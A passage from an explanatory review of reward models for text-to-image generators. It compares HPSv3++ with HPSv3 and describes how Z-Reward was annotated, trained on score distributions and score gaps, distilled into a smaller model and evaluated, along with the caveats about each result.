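| **HPSv3 on the newer underlying model** | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| **After the first stage** | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| **After the second stage** | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

Training on the attribute pairs made the model better at predicting attribute choices but slightly worse at predicting overall choices. The improvement could come from training on Qwen-Image's pictures for the first time rather than from the label format. The large gain in overall accuracy came in the second stage, which added no new human labels. Much of that gain may come from learning to rank generators, if HPDv3's pairs often compare a stronger generator with a weaker one. Fidelity accuracy also rose by eight points in that stage without any fidelity labels, so accuracy on an attribute can improve without labels for that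 attribute.

The developers also trained Qwen-Image with each reward model and asked 12 people to compare the results on 100 prompts. People clearly preferred the HPSv3++ version, choosing it 77.5% of the time. But HPSv3++ differs from HPSv3 in its underlying model, images, labels and training method, and the comparison tests these changes together. No version of HPSv3++ was trained on overall labels for the same Qwen-Image pictures, so the gain can't be attributed to asking about two dimensions.

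Results on automatic measures of prompt alignment were less consistent. After 500 training steps, the version of the generator FLUX.1-dev trained with HPSv3++ scored higher than the one trained with HPSv3 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects (0.903 against 0.825). It scored lower on CLIP's alignment score (0.246 against 0.263), and both versions were below the original generator's 0.271.

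### Half-point scores and a growing guide

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) kept absolute scores and put much more effort into defining them. Annotators scored alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A written guide describes which errors lead to which score. For example, one or two subtle defects give a 4, while more noticeable errors in the main subject give a 3. For each whole-number score on each dimension, the guide shows 15 to 20 example images, so an annotator can look for the one most like the new image. The researchers added unusual cases and replaced weak examples as the work went on. RubricRL, a method from November 2025, replaces such human judgements with a model that writes the criteria and grades the images against them.

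Annotators first scored each image on its own. They then compared images for the same prompt that had received the same whole-number score, and raised or lowered scores by half a point where they could tell the images apart. The training set includes only the work of annotators whose accuracy passed a threshold in a subsequent quality check.

Jin and colleagues report no agreement figure, and the threshold would make one hard to interpret. Accuracy is a reasonable standard for a defect such as an extra finger, but for aesthetics it partly measures whether an annotator shares the taste of the people who wrote the guide. Changing the guide could also make ratings less reliable, because the same image might get a 4 early in the project and a 3.5 after someone adds a new example.

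### What the annotators could see and the model couldn't

The guide creates the first of two mismatches that Jin and colleagues identify between annotators and reward models. An annotator can consult hundreds of example images. With four dimensions, five whole-number scores, 15 examples for each and 1,024 tokens per image, the pictures alone would take up

4 × 5 × 15 × 1,024 = 307,200 tokens

This is too much to give a reward model every time it scores an image. The model has to learn the standard from the scores, without the examples that defined it.

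The other mismatch comes from the half-point adjustments. Annotators saw several images for the same prompt, whereas the finished reward model scores one image at a time. An owl picture that first gets a 4 might drop to 3.5 next to a slightly better picture that also got a 4, or rise to 4.5 next to a slightly worse one. Its label depends on other pictures that the model isn't given, so the best the model can do is predict something near the average label.

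The gap between two images' scores is less affected. If an annotator decides that one owl picture is half a point better than another, the gap is the same whether they raise the better one's score or lower the worse one's. Jin and colleagues therefore train on both the scores and the gaps.

### Training on a distribution of scores

The larger of their two models, with 27 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning about one image and one dimension, then gives a probability for each possible score. The reward is the average of the scores, weighted by these probabilities. For example, if the model puts 30% on 3.5, 60% on 4 and 10% on 4.5, the reward is 3.9. Using only the most likely score would give 4 and ignore the other probabilities. In tests, using the average led to more accurate models.

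During training, the model earns one reward for getting close to the annotated score and another for matching the annotated gap. For an image with human score y and predicted average μ, the first reward is

1 − |μ − y| / 4

where 4 is the length of the scale. The second has the same form, with the predicted and annotated gaps in place of μ and y. Suppose annotators gave two images 4.5 and 3.5, and the model predicts 4.2 and 3.6. The first image earns 1 − 0.3/4, or 0.925, for its own score. The predicted gap is 0.6 instead of 1, so the gap earns 1 − 0.4/4, or 0.9. The Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing the two scores further apart. Here, a gap of 2 would be as wrong as no gap at all. Two additional losses train the score probabilities and the gaps directly, so the model doesn't have to discover the scale by trial and error.

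A smaller model with 9 billion parameters then learns to reproduce the larger model's probabilities without writing out any reasoning. It needs one output token per score instead of about 750, which makes it practical for training a generator.

Jin and colleagues justify the distribution by noting that people disagree about images. But most training images have only one human score, so the spread mainly reflects the model's own uncertainty. Several people scored each test image, but the researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores before combining the rest. Disagreement between people is therefore largely missing from both training and testing.

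The next table shows how often each version put two images for the same prompt in the same order as the human scores:

| Training method | 27-billion model (%) | 9-billion model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **No training on the scores** | 74.4 | 65.6 |
| **Supervised training on the scores** | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| **RewardDance, an earlier method** | 84.3 | 78.2 |
| **Reinforcement learning (GRPO)** | 86.0 | 77.0 |
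| **Rewards plus direct losses** | 89.6 | 84.0 |
| **Copying the larger model's probabilities** | – | 88.6 |

All the trained versions learned from the same attribute scores, so the comparison tests training methods, not label formats. Changing the method produced large gains, including 14 points over ordinary supervised training for the smaller model. A developer comparing two published reward models could therefore easily mistake a better training method for a better label format.

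Jin and colleagues call this measure human preference accuracy, but it compares the model with scores given under the guide. A model could match those scores perfectly and still fail to predict which image people would choose, for example if people care little about realism in a cartoon. The training data contain no overall preferences that could reveal such a failure.

Z-Reward scores each dimension in a separate pass, so its realism score can't influence its aesthetics score. The model can still learn any halo effect in the annotators' scores. The detailed error descriptions may have reduced this effect, but Jin and colleagues don't report the correlations between dimensions that would show whether they did. Some overlap between dimensions also seems likely from their definitions. An impossible shadow could lower both realism and physical plausibility, and a reward that adds the two scores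 would penalise it twice.

To train a generator, the developer has to combine the four scores into one reward. Jin and colleagues say only that the formula depends on the task. VisionReward learned its weights from overall choices, but here the developer has to decide how to weigh alignment against realism. All four scores rose during training, with realism and aesthetics improving faster at first. Professional annotators then compared the trained generator with the original on 400 prompts without knowing which was which. The share who found the new image better was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share who found it worse.

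The result shows that training a generator with a reward based only on attribute ratings can lead it to produce images that people like better overall. However, the comparison was with the generator before this training, not one trained on overall ratings of the same images, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from scoring four dimensions separately.
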